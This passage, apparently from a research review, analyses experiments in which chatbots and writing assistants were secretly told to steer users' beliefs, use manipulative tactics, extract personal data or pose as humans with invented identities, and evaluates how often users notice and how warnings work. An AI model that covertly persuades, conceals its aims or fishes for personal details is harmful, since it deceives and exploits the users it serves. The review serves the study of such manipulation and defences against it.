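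The assistant had six versions, which differed in whether its hidden incentive was harmful, prosocial or absent, and in whether it had information about the user's background. The harmful incentives were to make the user dependent on the assistant, put productivity before wellbeing, extract data, sell something or shape the user's beliefs about an issue. Each had a prosocial counterpart. For example, if a user said they were lonely, an assistant with the incentive to create dependence might present itself as the one place to turn to and mention that the user was introverted. The prosocial counterpart might offer support that left the user more independent.

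Steering is hard for a lonely person to detect when it consists of kindness, because she would have to suspect the kindness she came for. Nora can compare a subscription with her budget, but a lonely person has no such standard for judging how much warmth is too much.

The assistant moved people's beliefs by an average of about 16 points on the 100-point scale, counting movement in either direction. A smaller replication with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced almost the same figure. The median shift was close to zero, however, so some people's beliefs moved a lot while many others' moved little or not at all. A noticing rate for the whole group would combine these two kinds of people, who may differ in what they noticed.

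After the conversation, participants evaluated their conversational partner and wrote down their reflections. The main text of the paper doesn't compare these evaluations between the six groups, because it analyzes whether software can predict belief change. Comparing them would help show whether people react to concealment itself or only to advice that seems bad for them. In the first case, they should trust assistants with either kind of hidden incentive less than the neutral assistant. In the second, they should be no more suspicious of an assistant with a prosocial hidden incentive than of the neutral one.

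The second result would be a problem for definitions that make hiddenness central to manipulation, since users would be objecting to harm and not to secrecy. The first would need care to interpret, because the researchers also gave manipulation tactics to the assistants with hidden incentives. Lower trust in both the harmful and prosocial assistants could be a response to those tactics. A difference in trust between the two would be better evidence that people had detected the aim. With roughly 345 people for each kind of incentive, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

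In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, unwarned participants rated the assistant's good intentions 5.0 out of 7 on average. The evaluations could also help interpret this score, because ratings of a neutral assistant on the same statement would give some idea whether it is normal for any chatbot or unusually low.

### Ten thousand participants and no neutral chatbot

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments by researchers at Google DeepMind, with nine studies and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. The model argued for one side and concealed its aim. Its advice wasn't always bad, because there was a case for both sides.

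One group talked to a Gemini 3 Pro model with a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. A second group talked to a model that had a covert goal but no such techniques, and was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The third group turned over information cards, which were also slanted towards one side, instead of talking to a model.

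Participants could then act on their views by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus, for example to donate to a campaign or to try the supplement. The campaign and the supplement didn't exist, but participants thought they did. This is a stricter test of influence than rating an option for an imaginary buyer.

The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. The manipulative techniques often made no detectable difference to how many people changed their views or acted on them. In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative technique when the model had instructions to use them and 8.8% when it didn't, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Like the trial by Sabour and colleagues, this suggests that a model's influence comes mostly from its hidden goal.

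Participants rated their agreement with statements about the model, including how objective and helpful it was, on a five-point scale. The objectivity rating is the closest to a measure of suspicion, since someone who thinks the model is pushing one side would presumably rate it less objective. The paper's main text compares ratings across discussion topics but not between the two versions of the model. People who discussed supplements found the model less knowledgeable, helpful, enjoyable and engaging, and its arguments more repetitive, than people who discussed policy or investments did.

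The repetition people complained about could have been a clue to a hidden goal, since an assistant with such a goal might keep returning to one supplement. People who discussed supplements were also the hardest to influence, so some of them may have noticed what the model was doing and resisted it. But a dull assistant would produce the same pattern without anyone suspecting a motive. Akbulut and colleagues think the model's safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to its script, which would have made it more repetitive and less persuasive.

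Comparing objectivity ratings between the two versions would show whether people notice manipulative techniques. It couldn't show how often people suspect an honest chatbot, because both versions had a covert goal and the third group had no chatbot to rate. With more than 6,000 people talking to a model, this was the best opportunity so far to measure this false-alarm rate precisely, but that would have required a fourth group with a model that only answered questions about the funds or supplements.

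The policy studies contain one hint that users may recognise obvious pressure and resist it. People were less likely to adopt the model's view or act on it when the conversation included appeals to fear or guilt. But the model may equally have turned to these appeals when people already disagreed with it. The researchers also tested many such associations without correcting for their number, so some may be due to chance.

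The cover story may also have affected what people noticed. Participants in the investment and supplement studies believed they were testing a new AI platform. This gave them an innocent explanation for odd behaviour, since people expect faults in an unfinished product.

### Chatbots that fish for personal details

An assistant can also work against its user by collecting information. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, let 502 people chat about whatever they liked with one of four kinds of chatbot:

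- **Benign.** It had ordinary instructions to act as a conversational assistant.
- **Direct.** It asked for personal information at every turn.
- **Benefit first.** It answered the user's question and then asked for personal information.
- **Reciprocal.** It also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users that the conversation was confidential.

Participants thought the study was about their experience using a chatbot. They could see every request for information, but they didn't know that the researchers had told the model to build a profile of them. The objective was only partly hidden, so a participant could object to the questions without suspecting any purpose behind them.

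More than 90% of the people who talked to the three data-seeking chatbots disclosed some personal data, compared with 24% of those who saw a voluntary form promising a more personalised chat. The direct and benefit-first chatbots collected the most data, the reciprocal chatbot collected less, and the benign one collected very little.

Unlike the DeepMind experiments, this one had a benign chatbot for comparison, and the researchers asked everyone about trust and privacy risk. People considered the direct and benefit-first chatbots riskier than the benign one, trusted them less and thought they asked for too much. One participant felt "interrogated". The reciprocal chatbot collected significantly more data than the benign one, but people trusted it about as much and found its questions similarly relevant and justified.

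Zhan and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the three data-seeking chatbots asked for personal information, so the reciprocal chatbot didn't escape suspicion by asking less often. Its requests followed from what the user had just said, whereas the benefit-first chatbot interrupted a conversation about changing jobs to ask for the person's name and age. People seem to have judged how the chatbots asked more than how often. A few still objected to the way the reciprocal chatbot asked, including one who told it, "You don't need it. You're just an AI."

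The study found no significant difference in trust between the reciprocal and benign chatbots. However, the reciprocal chatbot may have lost a little trust that the study couldn't detect, because the groups had about 125 people each and the researchers chose that sample size to detect medium-sized effects. It is safer to conclude that the reciprocal chatbot aroused much less suspicion than the blunter chatbots did.

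Some participants protected themselves by lying, which gives this study another measure of wariness, one that doesn't depend on how people interpret a survey question. One participant gave a name and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons". The researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had given false details, then checked a sample of the answers against the recruitment website's records of details such as age and country. The answers were accurate in 57 of the 61 cases the researchers could check. Of the 40 people confirmed to have given false details, 33 had talked to the direct or benefit-first chatbot, 4 to the reciprocal one and 3 to the benign one.

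The low figure for the benign chatbot means little, since it seldom asked for anything that people might lie about. Comparing the reciprocal chatbot with the other two data-seeking ones is more informative, because all three asked about equally often. This comparison agrees with the survey answers and shows that people were wary during the conversation, not just in hindsight. Giving a false name also protects people, unlike a suspicion they first report in a questionnaire. But it doesn't show that they had worked out the chatbot's purpose, because some people give false names to any website that asks.

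These results are harder to interpret because the chatbots ran on three models that behaved differently. Those that ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, often stopped asking for information after the first few exchanges, so their users had less to notice. The largest model, Llama 3 70B, tended to ask several questions at once. Its users were more likely to say that it asked for too much, but they didn't consider it a greater privacy risk.

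### When the advice is defensible

Bad advice and intrusive questions give users something to object to. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report an experiment that removed this clue. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to continue a policy. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour, without the participants knowing. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option.

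The specialists went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. More than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

As a measure of detection, the 15% has the same weakness as the helpfulness ratings. Specialists who have to justify an analysis give their reasons but don't usually say who suggested them. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or just went along. Direct questions would have been more informative, such as whether the agent had seemed to prefer one option and whether the participant would have chosen differently without the agent.

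The specialists could probably have answered the first of those questions, since the agent argued openly for its side. The second would have been much harder. Nothing in the agent's arguments was wrong, so checking them would not have revealed that a coin flip had decided which side it took. The specialists could have discovered how much depended on the coin flip only by comparing notes with colleagues whose agents had favoured the other option.

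## Political opinions, writing assistants and evidence from everyday use

Political questions seldom have a right answer that a user could check an assistant's advice against. If Nora asks whether her city should spend more on policing or schools, a slanted reply may contain only true statements, so to detect the slant she would have to notice what the reply left out.

### Autocomplete with an opinion

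A writing assistant can also favor one side of an issue without giving any advice. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) studied assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence, as some email programs do. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. When a writer paused, the assistant offered a continuation in grey text, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key. For one group, the software added a hidden line to the text it sent to the language model GPT-3, asking for reasons why social media is good for society. A second group's assistant had the opposite instruction, and a third group wrote without an assistant.

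Assisted writers were about twice as likely as unassisted ones to argue the assistant's side in their posts. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the model, so they weren't just accepting every suggestion. Haste explains some of the effect, but writers who took four to six minutes still shifted about half as much as those who finished in under 160 seconds.

Participants' opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is modest given that the researchers made the model push one side as hard as they could.

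Jakesch and colleagues tested whether assisted writers noticed the slant by asking how far they agreed that "the writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced". They counted disagreement as noticing. Only 10% of writers noticed when the assistant shared their view of social media, and 30% noticed when it opposed their view. More than half of the writers whose view it opposed agreed that its suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

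These figures probably understate how many people noticed a slant. The statement combines two qualities, so a writer who found every suggestion reasonable but all of them on one side had no good answer. People also tend to agree with survey statements, especially polite ones, and here agreement counted as a failure to notice. A single sentence about cyberbullying isn't unbalanced, so writers had to judge balance across the whole series of suggestions. About one writer in four accepted no suggestions, so some may have read too few to see a pattern.

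Some of the complaints may also have been unrelated to the slant. Both assistants were slanted, and the unassisted group had no suggestions to rate, so the experiment did not measure how often people complain about a neutral assistant (the false-alarm rate).

The researchers could have made up for the missing neutral arm by asking writers whether the suggestions mostly praised social media, mostly criticised it or did both about equally. Because writers were randomly assigned to an assistant, the share of writers with the critical assistant who answered "mostly praised" would have given a false-alarm rate for the group with the favourable one. The question would also have measured identification, because a writer who merely felt that something was wrong would have had to name a direction.

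### Whether agreement hides a slant

Suppose Nora believes that social media harms teenagers and has just written that her niece sleeps badly. The assistant suggests a sentence about cyberbullying, and she accepts it because she was going to write something similar anyway. A writer who wanted to praise social media for keeping families in touch would have to ignore that sentence, and after the third such suggestion he might wonder why they kept failing to match what he wanted to say.

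Whether people agree with a view also affects what they consider balanced. Someone who thinks the case against social media is overwhelming sees a list of criticisms as a fair summary.

The gap between 10% and 30% fits this explanation but isn't a clean test of it. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand, and by then the assistants had affected the answers by about 14% of a standard deviation. A writer who adopted the assistant's view without noticing might sincerely remember having always held it, and the analysis would count her as having agreed from the start. Such misclassification would lower the noticing rate among people counted as agreeing and raise it among the others, even if agreement had no effect on noticing.

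That distortion is small and probably can't produce a threefold gap by itself. The word "reasonable" is a bigger problem. People tend to call a claim unreasonable when they think it is false, so some of the 30% may have rejected the assistant's arguments without noticing that they all favored one side. People are plausibly less likely to notice a slant they agree with, but this experiment doesn't measure how much less.

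The answers about influence show the opposite pattern. About 34% of writers who shared the assistant's view agreed that it had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", compared with about 20% of those who didn't. This makes sense, because writers who agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions, and "inspired" is a positive way to describe that help. Writers who disagreed with the assistant were less likely to think it had affected them, even though they were more likely to notice its slant.

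Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of the assistant's influence, which may be true but doesn't follow from these percentages. The favourable assistant raised the share who called social media good for society by 10 percentage points, so it could have changed as few as one answer in ten. Between two and three writers in ten said it had influenced them. Many of those who denied being influenced may have been right, at least about their opinions. Others were probably wrong about their posts, which the assistant affected more.

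Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants what they thought the study was about. Most said it was about opinions of social media or the use of writing assistants, and about 14% said it might be about the assistant's effect on people's opinions. The researchers use these answers to argue that participants weren't just trying to please them. The answers are also a rough sign that few people had worked out what was happening, although a question about whether the assistant had changed their thinking could have given some of them the idea.

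### Writers who knew about the slant

Sterling Williams-Ceci later led two more experiments with a team that included Jakesch, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some with an assistant that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote unaided. The difference appeared even among the about 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

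A third group read the model's arguments as a fixed list before they started writing. The list changed people's opinions less than the suggestions did. One explanation is that people persuade themselves when they write, whether they adopt the assistant's phrases or argue with them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a related change in which people using an opinionated assistant stop searching their own memories for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating on the ones it offers. A writer who is busy judging those suggestions has little reason to consider what the assistant never suggests.

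But people can also detect a model's bias more easily in a list. Anyone who reads six arguments in a row for standardised tests can tell which side they support, whereas the slant is less obvious when the same arguments arrive one at a time over several minutes. Since the arguments are the same, asking both groups which side the model favoured would show how much spreading them out hides the bias.

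In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Because it didn't rely on recalled opinions, this experiment is a much better test of whether agreement hides a slant. People again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group didn't. According to Dolan, a majority of those who saw slanted suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most said it hadn't influenced them. As in the 2023 experiment, many people may still have had doubts.

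The researchers also told some participants about the bias, either before they wrote or immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised, because they had expected people who knew about the bias to be less influenced.

This result affects how to interpret the low noticing rates, because telling people about the slant should have protected them if their views shifted only because they failed to see it. Some may have read the warning without connecting it to any particular suggestion, since each one looked harmless. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning may have to appear alongside the suggestions to work. Others may have understood the warning and found the arguments convincing anyway. People who heard about the bias only after writing would also have had to know how large the assistant's influence was to correct for it.

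The content of the warning also matters. Scientific American describes it as a warning about possible misinformation, while Dolan and Naaman both say it was about bias. Someone looking for misinformation checks whether each statement is true, and can miss the bias in a one-sided essay whose statements are all true.

The result is evidence against the idea that a simple warning removes most of the shift, but it doesn't show that warnings have no effect on writers. With 1,097 people divided between a control group, an unwarned group and two groups that learned of the bias, the experiment could easily have missed a one-quarter reduction in the shift.

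### Chatbots that belong to a party

Unlike autocomplete users, participants in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) could question the software freely. The 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each used a GPT-3.5 chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. They knew they were using AI language models, but the researchers didn't mention bias until after both tasks.

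Each person did two tasks. In the first, they formed opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve) and the Lacey Act of 1900. In the second, they acted as a city's mayor and divided money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare, then revised the budget after using the chatbot.

Participants shifted their budgets towards the chatbot's political side even when they belonged to the other party. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who consulted the liberal one gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6. Opinions on the obscure subjects mostly shifted the same way, but the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one on subjects that liberals usually support. The neutral chatbot also moved members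 of both parties in a liberal direction on those subjects.

At the end, participants said whether the model had been biased. Fisher and colleagues counted "likely yes" and "definitely yes" as correct for participants who had talked to a slanted chatbot, and "likely no" and "definitely no" as incorrect. By that standard, 54% of these participants were right, the same percentage in both parties.

That seems much better than the 10% and 30% among the writers in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, but participants in the two studies answered nearly opposite questions. The writers had to disagree with a favorable description of the assistant, while Fisher's participants only had to agree with a suspicion that the question itself raised, and "likely yes" is an easy answer for someone with a faint doubt. Fisher's participants also had more evidence, because almost half of them asked the chatbot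 for its opinion of the budget.

How well people detected the bias depends on the share who said yes about the neutral chatbot as well as the 54% who said yes about the biased ones. Fisher and colleagues present the figure as worryingly low, saying that "only about 54%" identified the bias. But 50% isn't the chance level for a yes/no question like this one, so a figure close to 50% doesn't show that people were guessing. If 20% said yes about the neutral chatbot, sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.9, which is respectable for a short conversation. If 45% did, it would be about 0.2. The main analysis includes everyone in the neutral arm whatever they answered, because the researchers were interested only in bias that people missed. A few people who called the neutral chatbot biased might have been right, since it moved people in a liberal direction on some subjects.

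The 54% also measures whether participants noticed a slant, not whether they identified its direction. A Democrat who talked to the liberal chatbot and thought it was secretly conservative would count as correct. Each party's percentage combines participants whose chatbot leaned their way with those whose chatbot leaned the other way, so it can't show whether people are less likely to notice a slant they agree with. Separating these two groups would be a fairer test of that than the one with the writers, because participants stated their party before the conversation.

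The researchers had GPT-4 classify the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations and found no significant difference between the slanted chatbots and the neutral one. The chatbots differed more in what they emphasised. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about investing in a more equitable society. Watching for persuasion techniques would therefore probably not have helped a mayor much in recognising the slant. She would have had to know which considerations a fair adviser would have raised.

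### Whether people who noticed moved less

Fisher and colleagues tested whether people who recognised the bias were less influenced by it, and found no significant difference in either task. They take this to suggest that the bias influenced both groups to a similar degree. They also acknowledge that the study may have had too few participants to detect a difference, and a rough calculation shows that this is a serious problem.

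About 50 Democrats consulted the conservative chatbot, and they cut education by an average of 5.7 points (95% interval 2.4 to 9.0). If half of them noticed the bias, the average cuts of the two halves would have to differ by 6 to 7 points to reach statistical significance, which is more than the average cut for the whole group. People who noticed the bias could have cut education half as much as the others, and the study would probably have missed the difference.

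Noticing wasn't randomly assigned either. Some conversations were presumably more slanted than others, and a more slanted reply could both move a person further and make the bias easier to see. The people who noticed would then include many who had received the most slanted replies, so if they moved as far as everyone else, noticing might have kept them from moving further. Participants also answered the question after both tasks, so some may have noticed too late to change their budgets.

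Fisher and colleagues contrast this result with the more hopeful finding that people who said they knew more than average about AI were slightly less influenced. The evidence for that finding is thin. The effect was significant for Democrats on subjects that conservatives support, and marginal for two budget items. Participants rated their own knowledge, and those who claimed more may have differed in other ways. Fisher and colleagues call these results hypothesis-generating, and their result about noticing is hypothesis-generating too.

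### Eight weeks with a stealthy chatbot

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject, and everyone in a steered group spent several minutes on it. People who use a chatbot at home mostly ask about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in this kind of everyday use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a custom-built chatbot that quietly argued against the user's existing view of a particular economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

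Eight weeks of covert influence moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a two-option question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The small average could have two explanations. Perhaps only one person in ten ever raised the policy, and the chatbot moved those people as far as an open conversation would have. The average over the whole group would then be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. In that case, stealth limits how many people hear the arguments, because a chatbot that brings up tax policy while someone is asking about pasta reveals its objective. Or perhaps everybody raised the policy, and the stealthy arguments were about a tenth as strong, because the chatbot can't argue forcefully without looking like an advocate. Both limits probably apply to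 some extent.

Conversation logs could help separate them. Researchers could compare users who raised the policy in the stealth group with users who raised it in the unmodified group. As long as the stealthy chatbot never brings up the policy first, these users should be alike until they first mention it. Comparing users who raised the policy with users who didn't would be a mistake, because those who raised it probably care more about politics.

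The 95% interval for this estimate would run from about −0.05 to 0.12 if the groups were equal in size and the analysis didn't adjust for people's earlier attitudes. Adjusting for them would narrow the interval. Even the top of the unadjusted interval is only a third of the effect of the open conversation, so the contrast between the two doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. This is a good argument about general-purpose chatbots and politics, but it applies much less to the case of Nora's fitness tracker, because everyone who opens a shop's chat window wants to talk about the shop's products. A writing assistant is somewhere in between, because it can slant an essay on fracking only when someone writes one, but it can then offer a suggestion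 at every pause.

The result also weakens the general claim that undetected steering succeeds. The laboratory studies support a narrower claim, that steering can work on people who report nothing unusual when the conversation is already about the relevant subject. Outside the laboratory, steering may go unnoticed mainly because it rarely happens. A low noticing rate in a field experiment would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing how many people had received a slanted argument. Subtlety also made the e-book chatbot less effective, leaving it with less than half the open version's influence on what shoppers chose.

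Persuasion can also work when it is open. Kalla's third group, whose conversation was openly persuasive, moved furthest. Evidence on announcing the intent to persuade is mixed. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports no detectable loss of effect on conspiracy beliefs when people knew the AI would try to persuade them, while *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing the intent made a chatbot less persuasive.

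A week before Kalla's paper appeared, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power of AI in experiments has not carried over to the real world. Tadepalli's examples of that power include a study by the UK AI Security Institute in which models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli reasons that if every campaign has access to such a tool, its effects should be visible by now. This argument is weaker for covert steering than for open campaigning, because observers would find little evidence of steering that nobody notices. Kalla's experiment could still detect an effect that no participant was aware of, because it compares the attitudes of randomly assigned groups.

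The stealthy chatbot always argued against the user's existing view, so the study did not test steering people further in the direction they already leaned. If agreement helps to hide a slant, the slant should be easiest to see when the chatbot opposes the user. A chatbot that pushed people further in their own direction would meet fewer objections and might attract less attention. It is unclear whether it would also move them further, because people who already agree have less room to move.

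### Covert accounts on Reddit

Another field experiment concealed the use of AI as well as its purpose. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. In 43% of them, the account claimed a personal identity, such as a trauma counsellor or an immigrant. The software also inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts to tailor its replies. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April 2025.

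The accounts operated for four months before that announcement, but this doesn't give a detection rate. Nobody asked the forum's users whether they suspected anything. Even an exact count of public accusations would miss any readers who only downvoted a suspicious comment or reported it privately. Nobody knows how many people read the comments either, so the count couldn't be converted into a rate.

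Readers also had little text to judge. The accounts posted in 1,515 different threads, with about one comment per thread and a median comment length of 226 words. An account that claimed to be a counsellor in one thread and something else in another would have looked suspicious to anyone who read its whole history, but few people do that before replying to a stranger.

The experiment also differed from the laboratory ones in what was hidden. Everybody on r/ChangeMyView knows that the people replying want to change their minds, so the intention to persuade was not hidden. The accounts concealed that they were software, that their life stories were invented and that the conversation was part of a study. Fisher's participants knew they were talking to a machine and had to work out that it favoured a party. A Reddit user who correctly identified an account as a bot might still not have known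 why it was posting.

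## Experiments that warn people or reveal the objective

Researchers can randomly choose whom to tell about the hidden objective. If the people they tell are less influenced than the rest, telling them was the cause. Comparing people who noticed the steering with those who didn't can't show whether noticing protects anyone, because researchers can't randomly assign people to notice.

### Labels during the conversation

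Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative messages during the conversation. They had 488 people ask an assistant for advice on a topic such as work habits or trusting companies with data. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and steered everyone towards a harmful belief, such as that overworking can lead to better outcomes. Of the participants, 238 used DISARM and 250 used an ordinary chat window.

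Both groups saw the same thing for the first three replies. Then the DISARM group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags appeared under the earlier replies that contained a manipulative tactic. From then on, every manipulative reply had a tag for emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might affect the reader, and the hidden incentive behind it. In Nora's case, the display would have highlighted the coffee comparison and added that the assistant might be trying to sell her something. A summary styled like a nutrition label showed counts of the tactics and incentives used so far.

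Belief shift is on the 100-point scale, and the other rows are average ratings from 1 to 7:

| | No labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the assistant's objective | 15.30 | 3.30 |
| Trusted its good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Called the advice biased, before debriefing | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Called the advice biased, after debriefing | 5.28 | 5.85 |
| Planned to act on some of the advice, before debriefing | 4.24 | 3.23 |
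| Planned to act on some of the advice, after debriefing | 3.63 | 2.81 |

The labels cut the average belief shift by 12 points, or 78%. The interval for the reduction is about 8 to 16 points, so the labels almost certainly had a large effect.

The 78% figure is less certain than the 12-point difference, because the experiment had no neutral arm. The researchers offered participants the topics on which they had given the lowest ratings for belief and confidence. An unusually low rating is partly due to chance, so a second rating tends to be higher even if nothing has happened in between. This should have affected both groups equally, so it shouldn't change the 12-point difference. But the 3.30-point shift that remained with labels may not have come from steering at all. The labels removed all of the steering's effect if an honest assistant would also have produced a shift of 3.30, but less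 than 78% of it if an honest assistant would have talked people out of the harmful belief.

The labels also drew on information that a real warning tool would not have. The researchers made the assistant plan each reply before writing it, choosing at most one tactic and one incentive, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. A company secretly steering its customers would not publish its chatbot's plans, so a real tool would have to work from the conversation alone. Smith and colleagues tried this and gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies independently and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance. The experiment shows what accurate labels can do, but nobody yet has a way to produce them from the conversation alone.

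The rise in perceived bias from 4.30 to 5.55 mostly shows that people read and believed the interface's labels, which had just told them that the assistant was manipulative, rather than that detection increased. Having been told this, some may also have been reluctant to admit on the belief slider that the assistant had changed their minds. A choice with money at stake would be harder to adjust for the sake of appearances.

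Smith and colleagues asked an open question about the assistant's aim, but they collected the answers for exploratory purposes and don't analyse them. The 250 answers from the unlabelled group could have provided a much better measure of detection. They would give an identification rate and show whether people who worked out the objective by themselves moved less. The answers from the DISARM group would show whether people had understood the objective or had only learned to call the chatbot manipulative.

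The debriefing roughly tests whether the timing of disclosure matters. When the unlabelled group learned about the hidden incentive, its average bias rating rose to 5.28, not far below the 5.55 that the DISARM group had given before its own debriefing. But the unlabelled group was more willing than the DISARM group to act on the advice (3.63 compared with 3.23), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. People who learned late may have already made up their minds, or they may have wanted to be consistent with the answer they had given a few minutes earlier. The researchers didn't ask them to rate the belief itself again after the debriefing, which would have shown whether a late disclosure undoes the shift.

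### Alerts that changed choices but not awareness ratings

In the DISARM experiment, awareness and influence moved in the expected directions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a stranger result with their AI Watchdog, an animated dog beside the chat window that barks when a separate language model classifies a reply as a dark pattern. The alert contains the name of the suspected tactic and a question about the exchange, but no instructions on what to do.

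The 150 participants were divided among five arms of 30. Two arms read a briefing on dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. Two arms got the barking dog, and in one of these the conversation stopped until the participant typed a response. The table shows the average share of manipulative replies that people flagged, and how often they went along with what the chatbot was steering them towards:

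| | Replies flagged | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alert that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written response | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alert significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot, by 18 percentage points (interval roughly 8 to 28). In the clearest example, half of the people with no help chose the hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable alert.

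The other three methods may also work. After each of the two briefings, rates were about 12 points below the control group's, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The two kinds of alert didn't differ significantly from each other either, so the apparent difference between them may be due to chance rather than to people being distracted by typing a response. The last suggestion in each task also went unanswered in 54 of 300 cases, which the researchers counted as resistance. If these cases were more common in the dismissable-alert arm than elsewhere, part of the 18-point difference would come from people who had stopped answering.

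Meanwhile, neither measure of awareness differed significantly between arms. Flagging was rare in every arm, and the average rating of how present dark patterns had been was 3.51 out of 7 with no help and 3.12 with the dismissable alert. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be distinct outcomes. If so, a detection rate would give little information about who needs protection.

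That conclusion may well be right, but these ratings are poor evidence for it. By the researchers' figures for the classifier, the average person in the dismissable-alert arm saw about 13 alerts in 28 replies. Someone who has watched a dog bark at nearly half of a chatbot's messages has surely noticed that something is supposed to be wrong with them. The group still rated dark patterns as slightly absent, most likely because the question used an unfamiliar term and failed to capture what people knew. They may also have decided that the dog was unreliable, with some justification, since about a third of its alerts were for replies that the researchers had scripted as neutral. Flagging is no better as a measure here, because the dog had already pointed out suspect replies.

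The hotel choice suggests how an alert could work without making people feel manipulated. Both hotels were real, and participants could follow a link to the hotels' prices and ratings. An alert might prompt someone to look again and use the prices and ratings to avoid the worse hotel, without forming any opinion about the chatbot's motives.

### Telling people what the chatbot is, or what it is for

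Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested whether such a notice protects people in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 adults in Britain each discussed one of 60 policies with a GPT-5.6 Terra chatbot that argued for it. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that persuasion was the goal.

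One group got no label. A second saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, stating that the chatbot was an AI. The third group's card also said that the chatbot had been told to change their opinion and to keep quiet about this, stated the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions. The chatbot's software had no information about which card a participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt to the card.

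Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label, by 13.1 points with the AI label, and by 6.3 points when people also knew about the intent. The evidence that the AI label failed is unusually strong because the researchers ran an equivalence test with a bound of 3.7 points, set in advance. The 90% interval ran from −2.0 to 2.1, within that bound.

The label failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Almost everyone who saw the label could recall it afterwards, so inattention doesn't explain the failure.

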